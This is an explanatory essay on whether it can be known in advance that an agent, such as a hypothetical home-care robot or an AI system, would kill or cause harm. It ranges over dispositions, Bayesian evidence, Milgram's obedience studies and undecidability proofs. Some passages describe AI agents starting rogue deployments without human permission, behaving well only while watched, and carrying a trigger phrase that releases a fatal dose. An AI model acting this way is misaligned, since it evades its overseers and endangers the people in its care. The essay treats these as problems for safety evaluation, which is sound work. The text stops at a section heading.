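# Predicting what an intelligent agent will do, and whether one can tell in advance that it would do harm

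## The question and the concepts it rests on

Predicting harmful behaviour means saying, before an agent acts, whether it will injure or kill. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, whether a person, a program or an idealised decision-maker. Parole boards make such predictions about prisoners, psychiatrists about patients, and engineers about machines. In artificial intelligence, the task may involve an agent that is cleverer than whoever is making the prediction. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the "prediction problem", and they think it is more basic than the better-known problem of giving AI systems the right values. They argue that one must know what kind of outcomes a system will work towards before one can know that it has the right values.

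Suppose that an engineer has to decide whether a home-care robot may leave the laboratory. The robot lifts patients out of bed, reads their prescriptions and hands them their medicines. It has strong arms and a key to the drug cabinet. Before signing the release, the engineer asks whether it would commit murder. That could mean any of the following:

1. What will the robot do next?
2. Will it ever kill anyone?
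3. Is there any possible circumstance in which it would kill?
4. How probable is it that the robot will kill someone within a stated period, such as a year, across a stated set of situations, such as ordinary homes?
5. Does one method exist that answers any of these questions correctly for every possible agent?

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. If a robot shuffles the order of its rounds at random, nobody can forecast which room it will enter next, but the shuffling doesn't make it more dangerous. Similarly, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody needs to foresee every move made by AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. A safety assessor has to foresee whether the behaviour tends towards acceptable outcomes.

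One killing would prove that the robot will kill at some point, but no period of harmless service can prove that it never will. Whether it ever kills also depends on luck. A robot that would poison any patient who insulted its maker might work for twenty years without hurting anyone, because no patient happened to do so. We could ask instead whether the robot would kill in any possible circumstances. The answer for this robot is yes, but it is also yes for most people, who would kill in some imaginable situation, for instance to save a child from an attacker. The engineer therefore learns very little from a yes until someone specifies which circumstances count, and how a standing tendency like this robot's (a disposition) differs from a mere possibility.

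The question about probability is the one the engineer can use, provided that the answer states how many robots and what period it covers, and what conditions it assumes. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance per robot per year of causing a death means one death a year on average when ten thousand robots are in service. An estimate for ordinary homes does not apply to a home where a relative stands to inherit and has learned to edit prescriptions.

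Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, gives definitions that make these differences exact. In each cycle the agent performs an action *y* and the environment then returns a perception *x*. The record of these cycles, *y*₁*x*₁*y*₂*x*₂…, is the history. A policy is the rule that fixes the agent's action for each history, which Jilk writes as a map P: H → Y from histories to actions. If the agent acts partly at random, the policy fixes the probability of each action instead. A human nurse has a policy in this sense, even though nobody has written it down, because the policy is whatever the nurse would do in each situation.

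The robot's next action is then the value of P for the history so far. Whether it will ever kill depends on the one history produced by running P in the actual world. The question about possible circumstances covers every history that P could produce in any environment. Answering the question about probability requires weighting those histories by how often they would occur in the stated homes. A general method would take a description of any P as its input.

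The word "murder" adds a complication because it covers what an agent intends, what it does and what follows. A robot that gives a patient a fatal dose because the pharmacy mislabelled the box has killed without meaning to. If a robot poisons a patient's tea but the patient never drinks it, the robot has acted on an intention to kill without causing a death. Jilk complains that writers on AI safety do not always distinguish intentions, actions and consequences. People ultimately care about consequences, and an intention matters to a predictor mainly as a sign of consequences to come.

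### All agents and this agent

For agents that are programs, computability theory shows that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it will do harm. This does not rule out knowing something about a particular robot.

When Alfonseca and colleagues published an argument of this type about superintelligent machines in 2021, many popular accounts took it to show that safe design was impossible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are much more pessimistic about AI, agree on this point. They observe that people build reliable calculators even though there is no general method for telling whether an arbitrary program will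 behave like one.

An impossibility result about all agents rules out a single method that works on every agent, including agents built to defeat it. This kind of impossibility cannot arise for a single robot and a single yes-or-no question. The robot either would kill in the stated circumstances or would not, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. To find out which program is right, the engineer needs evidence or a proof about this robot.

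Particular cases are still hard. CSER grants that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to foresee in practice. Jilk points out that a proof about one agent remains possible, and that it is easy to prove an agent harmless if it never outputs an action, but the developer must redo the proof after every change to the code. For an agent that learns, the proof must also cover how it would learn from every possible sequence of perceptions.

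*Rice's theorem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, notes that a procedure may still sort a large class of programs correctly if its users accept that it will fail on others. That might be enough for the engineer, whose robot only has to fall inside the class.

### Able to kill, and inclined to

A capability is something an agent is able to do, and a propensity is something it tends to do when able. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say that a system has the capability for X if it would usually succeed at X if it tried. Their example is a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. The home-care robot also has a capability for harm, because anything strong enough to lift a patient is strong enough to smother one. The engineer cannot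 remove that capability without leaving the robot unable to do its job, so any reassurance has to come from the robot's propensities, or from the locks and people around it.

Researchers have measured capabilities for much longer than propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports tests of four propensities, including risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities differed in how well they performed tasks, and their propensities predicted the differences. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since released test materials for 28 propensities, including need for power and psychopathy, each on a scale from −3 to +3. None of the 28 is a tendency to kill, so an assessor would have to infer that from broader traits, much as one does with people.

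A capable and ill-disposed agent also needs an opportunity to do harm. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) therefore consider means, motive and opportunity, since harm requires all three. They expect arguments that a model lacks the means to become untenable soonest, because models keep getting more capable, and arguments about motive to matter most in the long run.

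METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, applied the scheme to real agents in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months. Because this judgement covers particular agents at a particular time, METR could reach it without a method that works for every agent.

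### Where the evidence comes from

Observed behaviour is the most familiar source of evidence. It includes how an agent acts in deployment and in tests such as "honeypots", staged situations in which a model seems to have an unwatched opportunity to act against its developer. It also includes what an agent says about itself, though this is weaker evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a language model's answer to a short written dilemma is a poor guide to what it does once it has tools, long streams of messy input and real actions to choose from. Even good tests directly measure behaviour only under the conditions tested, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

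An assessor can also examine an agent's internal workings, such as a program's code, the learned numbers inside a neural network or, in principle, a person's brain. For simple agents, this works better than watching their behavior. CSER imagines a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. The message is not evidence of safety, since a dangerous program could print it too, but a quick look at the code shows that the program is harmless. Modern AI models are much harder to read, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that researchers do not yet understand the models' internals well enough for rigorous safety evaluation.

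A prediction can also draw on how the agent came about, which for a person means upbringing and for an AI system mostly means training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. It learns to prefer red ground, but its trainers think it has learned to solve labyrinths. If it later has access to red paint, it may start painting the floor. A training record shows what the trainers rewarded, but more than one tendency can fit the same rewards.

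The last source is the record of similar agents. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, in the text published among the *AI Act Documents*, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for harm to come about, if the new model scores no higher on relevant capability tests (negligible differences aside), and if it knows of no other difference likely to raise the risk materially. The comparison is only as good as the reference model, and the code sets conditions for which models qualify. One way to qualify is to have been on the market before the code appeared, as long as the developer knows the model well and has no reasonable ground to think its risks unacceptable. A bad record is also evidence, and Delaney and colleagues want developers to explain why serious misbehaviour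 in a competitor's model is not to be expected in their own, since the theoretical causes are not specific to one company's training.

### Two errors and the arithmetic of evidence

Whatever the evidence, the engineer can make two kinds of error, clearing a harmful agent or condemning a harmless one. Computer scientists call a checker sound if it never clears a harmful agent, and complete if it clears every harmless one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a checker that condemns every agent is sound. When the evidence is imperfect, a stricter standard usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

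Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a form of it in odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a test that raises an alarm, it is the rate of true alarms divided by the rate of false ones.

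To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose that one in a thousand of the robot designs that reach the engineer is dangerous, meaning that it would kill a patient within a year of ordinary service. This proportion, the base rate, gives starting odds of 1 to 999. A staged test raises the alarm for 90 per cent of dangerous designs and 5 per cent of harmless ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. After an alarm, the odds of danger are 18 to 999, a probability of just under 2 per cent. Most of the designs that set off the alarm are therefore harmless, even though the test is fairly good. If the test raises no alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, and the odds of danger fall to roughly 1 to 9,500.

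If one design in ten had been dangerous, the same alarm would have meant a two-in-three chance that the design was dangerous. So the base rate matters as much as the test's accuracy, and it is often harder to find. The encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic* recommends using the rate in the most relevant sub-population, which for a doctor might be patients of the same age. For a new kind of robot, it is far from clear which machines belong in that sub-population.

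The same article describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, which explains why a long run of passed tests can be weak evidence that a robot is harmless. If a dangerous robot is as likely to pass a test as a harmless one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Repeating the test doesn't help, because a robot that passed because it kills only when the cameras are off will pass again whenever they are on. Likelihood ratios can simply be multiplied only when the results are independent under each hypothesis.

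### What "reliable" could mean

The strictest sense of "reliable" is certainty. Jilk labels some histories Good and counts an agent as verified only if, after every Good history, it chooses an action that keeps the history Good whatever the environment does next. Jilk doubts that anyone will meet this standard for general artificial intelligence and would like people to stop using words such as "guarantee" and "ensure" when discussing it.

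A bounded error rate is a weaker requirement. The engineer might require a method that, over a stated population of robots and range of homes, clears at most one dangerous design in ten thousand. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would accept probabilistic predictions of AI behaviour only if the error margin were fixed beforehand and there were a proof that the predictions stay within it. They know of no method that meets these conditions for systems likely to be generally intelligent.

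Most practical assessment requires only a prediction good enough for the decision at hand. Delaney and colleagues ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It doesn't have to be a formal proof or show that the risk is zero. For a model used inside a company, the developer would argue that it adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This standard is workable, but lenient if the public systems are themselves dangerous. The European code has developers set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance.

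How sure the engineer must be that a robot is safe before releasing it depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If the engineer counts releasing a killer as a thousand times worse than shelving a harmless robot, release makes sense once the odds of danger fall below 1 to 1,000. The robot that passed the staged test, at 1 to 9,500, can then be released. If releasing a killer is ten thousand times worse, the odds must fall below 1 to 10,000, so the same robot stays in the laboratory.

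## What it means to say that an agent would kill

The robot that would poison any patient who insulted its maker has a disposition to kill. Philosophers usually study dispositions through tamer examples, such as the tendency of a glass to break when someone strikes it. Their traditional account is the simple conditional analysis:

x is disposed to do A in circumstances C if and only if x would do A were C to obtain.

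On this account, an engineer who wants to know whether the robot has the disposition has to work out what it would do if insulted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the account's supporters, and the account gives sensible answers most of the time. But an agent's behaviour can fail to match its disposition, and people who guard dangerous agents cause this mismatch on purpose.

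### Finks, masks and mimics

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample involving a device he called an electro-fink, which senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live. It can also run in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead on contact. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that the reversed device could be as ordinary as a fast circuit-breaker. The live wire is disposed to electrocute anyone who touches it, yet nobody who touched it would die, because the breaker would cut the current before it could kill them. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it.

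Suppose the home-care robot's software is set to release a fatal dose if a visitor types a certain phrase, but the manufacturer monitors the robot's messages and would overwrite the software before the drug drawer opened. Nobody would die if a visitor typed the phrase, so the simple analysis implies that the robot is not disposed to kill on receiving it. Lewis's argument about a similar case suggests that it is. He imagines a sorcerer who will toughen a fragile glass the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, and Lewis holds that duplicates subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. The protected glass is therefore as fragile as the others, and by the same reasoning the monitored robot is as disposed to kill as an unmonitored copy.

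A fink can also supply a missing disposition. The robot's software might be harmless while an intruder waits to install a lethal version as soon as someone types the phrase. The robot would then kill if someone typed the phrase, although it has no disposition to kill before the installation.

A mask, a term from Mark Johnston, leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. Alexander Bird calls this an "antidote", which *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) explains as an interference with the chain of events that the stimulus sets off. A poison is still disposed to kill when a person who has swallowed it takes the antidote in time. Similarly, a prisoner bent on strangling his cellmate is still disposed to do so when the guards handcuff him. Masks and finks differ once the protection is gone. The prisoner is as dangerous as before when the handcuffs come off, whereas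 the robot with overwritten software stays safe after the manufacturer stops watching.

In a case of mimicry, the result occurs although the agent lacks the disposition. Lewis describes Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who picks on Willie gets hurt, but the disposition responsible is his brother's. Similarly, a harmless scheduling program might send a routine message that makes a faulty drug pump kill a patient. Indirect killing isn't always mimicry, though. Lewis notes that HIV kills by weakening the body's defences so that other infections become fatal, and everyone still counts it as a lethal virus. Anyone asking whether an agent would kill therefore has to say whether deaths it causes indirectly count.

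Lewis repairs the analysis by bringing in the agent's intrinsic properties. Roughly, x is disposed to do A in C if x has some intrinsic property such that, if C obtained and x kept that property for long enough, the two together would cause x to do A. For the monitored robot, the property is its code. If the robot kept its code and received the phrase, it would kill the patient, so it has the disposition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this doesn't deal with masks, since the handcuffed prisoner keeps all his intrinsic properties and yet doesn't strangle anyone. Lewis handles masks by describing the circumstances more exactly, so that a poison is something disposed to kill if swallowed *without its antidote*.

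Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, rejects Lewis's verdict on the sorcerer's glass. He grants that the glass is fragile in the ordinary sense but denies that it is disposed to break when struck, because dispositions of that kind depend on surroundings. For example, a match in a kitchen is disposed to light, but its duplicate in a vacuum is not. He would therefore include the environment in the description of the stimulus. The engineer doesn't have to settle this dispute, but does have to ask separately whether the robot would kill in this house with the manufacturer watching and whether its software would kill if someone copied it to a machine that nobody watches.

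### Murder, other killing and harm

The act needs to be defined as carefully as the circumstances. In English law, murder is an unlawful killing with the intention to kill or cause serious injury. Most other ways of causing a death lack that intention. For example, a nurse may give morphine for pain while foreseeing that it could shorten the patient's life, or may fail to notice that a patient is choking.

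A test with a dummy patient can show what the robot did and whether it would have been fatal. The tester also needs a record of what came before because, as Jilk observes, one can't distinguish actions by context using only an agent's outputs. For example, a robot that hands over ten tablets could be giving the patient a week's supply or an overdose.

The engineer has to vary the case to learn about intention. Suppose the robot gives a patient in pain a dose of morphine that is likely to kill. The engineer can run the case again with a safer painkiller available that works equally well. A robot that aims only to relieve pain now has a reason to switch, while one that aims to kill the patient has a reason to keep using morphine. If the robot is a program, the engineer can restore the same starting state for each run, which is impossible with a human nurse. The result is still only evidence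 about intention, since the robot might keep using morphine because it doesn't know about the other drug, or switch because it suspects a test.

Omissions are harder to interpret. If a patient chokes while the robot stands still, the test records a death and a lack of movement. Whether the robot chose to let the patient die depends on whether it noticed the choking and knew how to help, and the engineer has to check both separately. The same problem affects tests that give an AI model the chance to let someone die. Finding out whether a death was intended is worthwhile because the remedies differ. Better labels would prevent a death from a mislabelled drug but would not stop a robot that meant to kill.

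Harm is a different notion from killing or murder. On the most widely discussed definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off overall had it not happened. Death usually harms people because it deprives them of a life worth having. But on this account, murdering a patient who had only hours of agony left might not harm them.

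The account runs into difficulty when there is a back-up cause. Suppose two robots have the same faulty instructions. The first gives a patient a fatal dose, and if it hadn't, the second would have given the same dose a moment later. The patient would have been no better off without the first robot's act, so by this definition that act did no harm. The second robot did nothing, so neither robot counts as having harmed the patient, even though the patient died. A defender could compare the death with what would have happened if both robots had been absent, but then needs a rule for deciding which other agents to remove from the comparison. Back-ups would be common in a fleet of identical machines, and a safeguard that relied on a robot's own estimate of the harm it was about to do would have to allow for them. It is simpler for an engineer to ask about deaths than about harm.

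### Why the question needs circumstances

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as killing, "would it kill?" has no answer until someone specifies the circumstances. The argument has four steps:

1. Almost any agent that is able to kill would do so in some possible circumstances.
2. A yes about *some* circumstances therefore doesn't separate the dangerous agents from the rest.
3. If the question is whether the agent would kill in *all* circumstances, the answer is no for almost every agent. Even a serial killer leaves most people alone.
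4. An informative answer must therefore concern a limited set of circumstances, and for the same agent different sets give different answers.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Many peaceful people would kill an attacker if they had no other way to survive, and armies have turned millions of ordinary conscripts into people who kill strangers. Others would kill if a kidnapper threatened their children. We can also infer different things about the agent from each case. English law permits reasonable force in self-defence, even if the attacker dies, but does not accept duress as a defence to murder.

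Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. If someone hid the pill in his food, he would become a killer, but so would almost anyone. We therefore learn no more about Gandhi's present character from this case than we learn about the harmless robot from the waiting intruder. Such a change is more likely for a program, since anyone who can retrain it can in effect give it the pill. The engineer therefore has to say whether the circumstances include changes to the agent itself.

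People understand the question "would he kill?" because the context shows which situations are meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the sentence "Arsenic is poisonous", which normally means that it is poisonous to humans. When people ask about a neighbour, they mean roughly the situations that neighbours get into. A new kind of machine has no familiar range of situations, so the person asking has to specify one.

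The first premise also needs to exclude cases in which someone has rigged an otherwise harmless output to cause a death. For example, someone could wire a pocket calculator to a bomb so that the answer 7 set it off, and the calculator would then "kill" whenever a user added 3 and 4. If such cases counted, the premise would be trivially true of every program that produces output. Once they are excluded, a calculator would not kill in any circumstances, but a robot that lifts patients might.

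### Ordinary people under orders

Small details of a situation can matter more than anyone expects. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what they thought was a memory study at Yale University. Each man saw a "learner", who was Milgram's accomplice, strapped into a chair in the next room, and then read out word pairs to him. For each wrong answer, the man had to give the learner an electric shock, going one switch higher every time. The machine was fake, but its 30 switches were marked from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then made no more sound. Whenever the man balked, an experimenter in a grey coat used up to four set prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must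 go on."

Of the 40 men, 26 went to 450 volts and none stopped before 300. Many of them sweated, trembled and stuttered. Milgram had also given 14 psychology students a detailed description of the set-up and asked them how 100 Americans would behave. On average they predicted that 1.2 per cent would go to 450 volts, and no student predicted more than 3 per cent. Their average was too low by a factor of more than fifty even though they knew the circumstances, so a precise question does not guarantee a good prediction.

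Milgram went on to run more than twenty versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6 per cent went to the maximum. The rate varied enormously:

| What was different | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 |
| Two fellow "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
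| The experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 |
| The participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The learner cried out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| The learner only pounded on the wall (the 1963 experiment) | 26 of 40 |
| Someone else pressed the switch | 37 of 40 |

Ethical rules now prevent anyone from repeating the full procedure. Jerry Burger's 2009 replication stopped just after 150 volts, the level at which the learner first demands to be let out in the version Burger copied. He had noticed that 79 per cent of Milgram's participants who passed that level went on to the end. According to The Psychologist, 70 per cent of Burger's participants were willing to go past it, against 82.5 per cent of Milgram's. *Our Ongoing Willingness to Obey Morally Objectionable Orders*, in Pacific Standard, describes a Polish replication in which 90 per cent went as far as 150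 volts. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports the same 90 per cent among participants who only tested the learner and 77.5 per cent among those who had first taught him the material, but with 40 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. These studies suggest that people still obey at the lower levels. Any estimate of how many would go to 450 volts is extrapolated from Milgram's own participants.

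It is less clear how much any of this shows about killing. The experimenter assured the men that the shocks would cause "no permanent tissue damage", so a man who believed him thought he was causing pain, not death. Some may not have believed the shocks were real. Milgram reported that nearly all his participants were convinced, and on average they rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, cites later archival work reporting that many participants had doubts, and argues that Milgram adjusted the procedure to produce high obedience and then presented the results selectively. He does not deny that the situation influenced people.

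Disbelief can't be the whole explanation for obedience, because people also obey when the shocks are real. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed in earlier studies by the same researcher, which tested coercive orders, including orders to give someone real shocks. But real shocks aren't necessarily dangerous. The safest interpretation of Milgram's first experiment is that most participants would inflict what they believed was severe pain on a protesting stranger, and continue after the stranger fell silent, if a scientist in the room insisted.

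### Character and situation

The philosophers Gilbert Harman, in a 1999 paper, and John Doris, in his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, used experiments like Milgram's to question whether people have character traits in the usual sense. They argued that people with a trait such as compassion would behave compassionately across a wide range of situations, but in the experiments trivial changes of situation make most people behave quite differently. Harman concluded that there may be no such thing as character, and that people mistakenly explain conduct by character and overlook the situation. Doris accepted that people have narrow traits, tied to particular kinds of situation, but thought that few have broad ones. If they are right, knowing that someone is kind at home reveals little about what that person would do under orders.

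The main reply is that traits show up in averages. The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that a single act is as poor a measure of a trait as a single question is of someone's knowledge of history, and that behaviour becomes much more consistent when researchers average it over many occasions. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that how aggressive people are in one situation correlates at only 0.3 with how aggressive they are in another, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If every pair of situations has this correlation *r*, the average over *n* situations correlates with the average over *n* others at

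*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 20 situations, that comes to about 0.9. Someone who is more aggressive than others over one month will very probably still be more aggressive than others over the next.

I think this reply succeeds as a defence of traits, but it is less useful for predicting a killing. A murder is one act in one situation. On the same assumptions, even a person's average behaviour over unlimited past situations correlates with their behaviour in a single new one at no more than the square root of *r*, or about 0.55. Situationists therefore have a point about single acts, but they still have to account for differences between people, since 14 of Milgram's 40 men refused in the same situation in which 26 obeyed.

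### An act, a set of circumstances and a probability

The word "would" is too imprecise to define a disposition. Hájek objects to the simple conditional analysis, on which a wine glass is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. A glass with a 90 per cent chance of breaking when struck is fragile, but it is false that it *would* break, because it might not. Changing "would" to "would probably" doesn't help if the glass has one strong spot, since a blow that landed there would probably leave it whole. A disposition also doesn't have to show itself most of the time. Hájek suggests that rattlesnakes are disposed to attack when provoked even if they do so less than half the time. Similarly, a man who stabs someone in one out of every fifty drunken quarrels is dangerous, although he probably wouldn't stab anyone in any given quarrel.

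David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, comes closer to what an engineer needs. They hold that x is disposed to do A in C if x would do A in a suitable proportion of the fully specific cases that fall under C. This copes with finks and masks as long as they are present in only a few of the cases. The trouble is that there are infinitely many possible cases, and it is hard to say what a proportion of them means. An engineer can get round this by grouping the cases into kinds and weighting each kind by how often it is expected to occur:

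probability of A in C = sum over kinds of case of (share of C that is of this kind × probability of A in this kind)

Suppose the act is giving a fatal dose and the circumstance is that a visitor asks the robot to double a patient's medicine. In 99 per cent of such requests the visitor has made an honest mistake, and the robot gives a fatal dose once in 10,000 times. In the other 1 per cent the visitor shows the robot a forged doctor's order, and it gives a fatal dose half the time. The probability of a fatal dose is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about one in 200 requests. If the visitor is a relative who wants the patient dead and knows to use a forged order, the probability is one in two.

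## Whether a program's code can show that it will never cause harm

The figure of one fatal dose in 200 requests depends on a guess about how often visitors forge doctors' orders. The engineer could avoid guessing by proving from the robot's code that it never gives a fatal dose, whatever a visitor does. Such a proof makes more sense for a program than for a person, because the code and the inputs together determine everything the program does. The proof is sometimes easy, as when no instruction in the code can open the drug drawer and so the program never opens it.

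But no single method works for every program. This follows from a theorem about whether a program ever stops.

### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. A program that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number never halts. The halting problem is to work out, from any program's code and input, whether the program will halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

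The usual proof starts by supposing that such a program exists. Call it H. Given the code of a program *p* and an input *x*, H answers "yes" if *p* halts on *x* and "no" if it runs forever. Code is only text, so one program can take another's code as its input, or even its own. A programmer who had H could therefore write a program G that works as follows:

1. G receives the code of some program *p*.
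2. G uses H to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own code.
3. If H answers "yes", G goes into an endless loop. If H answers "no", G stops.

When G runs on its own code, it loops forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will loop forever. H is wrong either way, so no program can always be right about halting.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question decidable if one procedure answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop, is undecidable. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that as far as physicists know, no physical device can compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute given enough time and memory. The limit would therefore apply even to a superintelligent inspector. The proof takes any proposed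 checker H and builds a program G that contains H and does the opposite of what H predicts. Some other checker may well be right about G, so the proof doesn't produce a program whose halting nobody could ever work out.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, carried the result over to harm. Suppose that a checker called Harm can tell, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

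1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Harm people.

The first step happens inside the computer and harms nobody, and the second step happens only if the first one finishes. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*, so anyone with the checker could use it on HaltHarm to find out whether *T* halts on *I*. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No program can solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

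The proof is correct, but Alfonseca and colleagues draw a more doubtful conclusion from it about superintelligence. They assume that a superintelligent program could simulate any other program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that its language would include at least one instruction that harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute whether it will do harm, and therefore that nobody can reliably contain it.

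Undecidability can arise even for a single robot, if there is no limit to its possible inputs. For example, a home-care robot might carry out any program a visitor types, including programs that tell it to give a fatal dose. No procedure can sort all the programs a visitor might type into those that would make the robot kill and those that wouldn't. But the engineer doesn't need to sort them, because some of them would obviously make the robot kill.

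A second robot might also be able to simulate any program, but have no way of passing the results to the drug drawer. The engineer can easily show that this robot never opens the drawer. So a robot's ability to simulate a program that kills doesn't imply that the robot would kill, or that nobody can find out whether it would.

### What Rice's theorem covers

Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to a theorem H. G. Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property.

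A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on what output, if any, the program gives for each input. For example, "gives the correct dose for every body weight" is semantic, but "has fewer than 10,000 lines" is not, and anyone can check that by counting the lines. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. If every program had it, a procedure that always answered "yes" would be right.

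The proof generalizes HaltHarm. For any semantic, non-trivial property, we can assume that a program which never gives any output lacks it, because if such a program has the property, we can use the opposite property instead. Since the property is non-trivial, some program *q* has it. For any *T* and *I*, we can write a program that first runs *T* on *I* and, if that finishes, treats its own input exactly as *q* would. If *T* halts on *I*, the new program gives the same outputs as *q* and so has the property. If *T* never halts on *I*, the new program never gives any output and so lacks the property. A procedure that decided the property for every program would therefore also decide halting.

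As Fox points out, the theorem still leaves room for a proof about a particular program.

### Confirming harm and confirming harmlessness

Calling harm undecidable leaves out a difference between the two possible answers, that a program will cause harm and that it won't. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who must decide which of them may run. A program must never perform a particular operation, such as opening a safe. The gatekeeper may read the code and run it for as long as necessary, but must back every verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check.

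Computer scientists call unsafe programs confirmable, which means that some procedure eventually recognises every unsafe program and never accepts a safe one. The gatekeeper can run the program in isolation and wait for it to open the safe. The number of steps this took is the evidence, and anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. Safe programs are not confirmable, because if they were, the gatekeeper could search at the same time for evidence that a program is safe and evidence that it is unsafe. One search would always succeed, so the question would be decidable, which it is not.

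A rule that requires action is even harder to check. Suppose that the robot must eventually answer every call from a patient, with no deadline. Watching it can't confirm that it keeps the rule, because it may ignore the next call, or that it breaks the rule, because an answer may still be on its way. Pérez-Acle proves that for this kind of rule neither the programs that comply nor those that violate it are confirmable. Anyone who counts fatal neglect as killing therefore has good reason to set a deadline. If the robot must answer within a minute, a minute of silence proves a violation.

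Even a short, simple program can be hard to classify as safe or unsafe. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not such a sum. The program is a few lines long and easy to understand. It is safe if and only if Goldbach was right, which mathematicians have not settled in nearly three centuries. They have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so any test that a gatekeeper could run in practice would let the program through.

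Advances in mathematics can show that programs like this one are safe. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker form of the conjecture, in which the two numbers need not be prime but must each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 8 qualifies because it is 2 × 2 × 2. A program that opens the safe only if it finds an exception to the weaker statement will therefore never open it, and a gatekeeper can now know this.

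The gatekeeper also has to check that a proof is about the right statement. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture in the proof language Lean, so that 3 and 3 counted as a suitable pair of primes for every even number from 6 upwards. All six proof checkers that Karazoupis used accepted the result, and they were correct to do so because the misstated claim was true.

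### A program that runs its own checker

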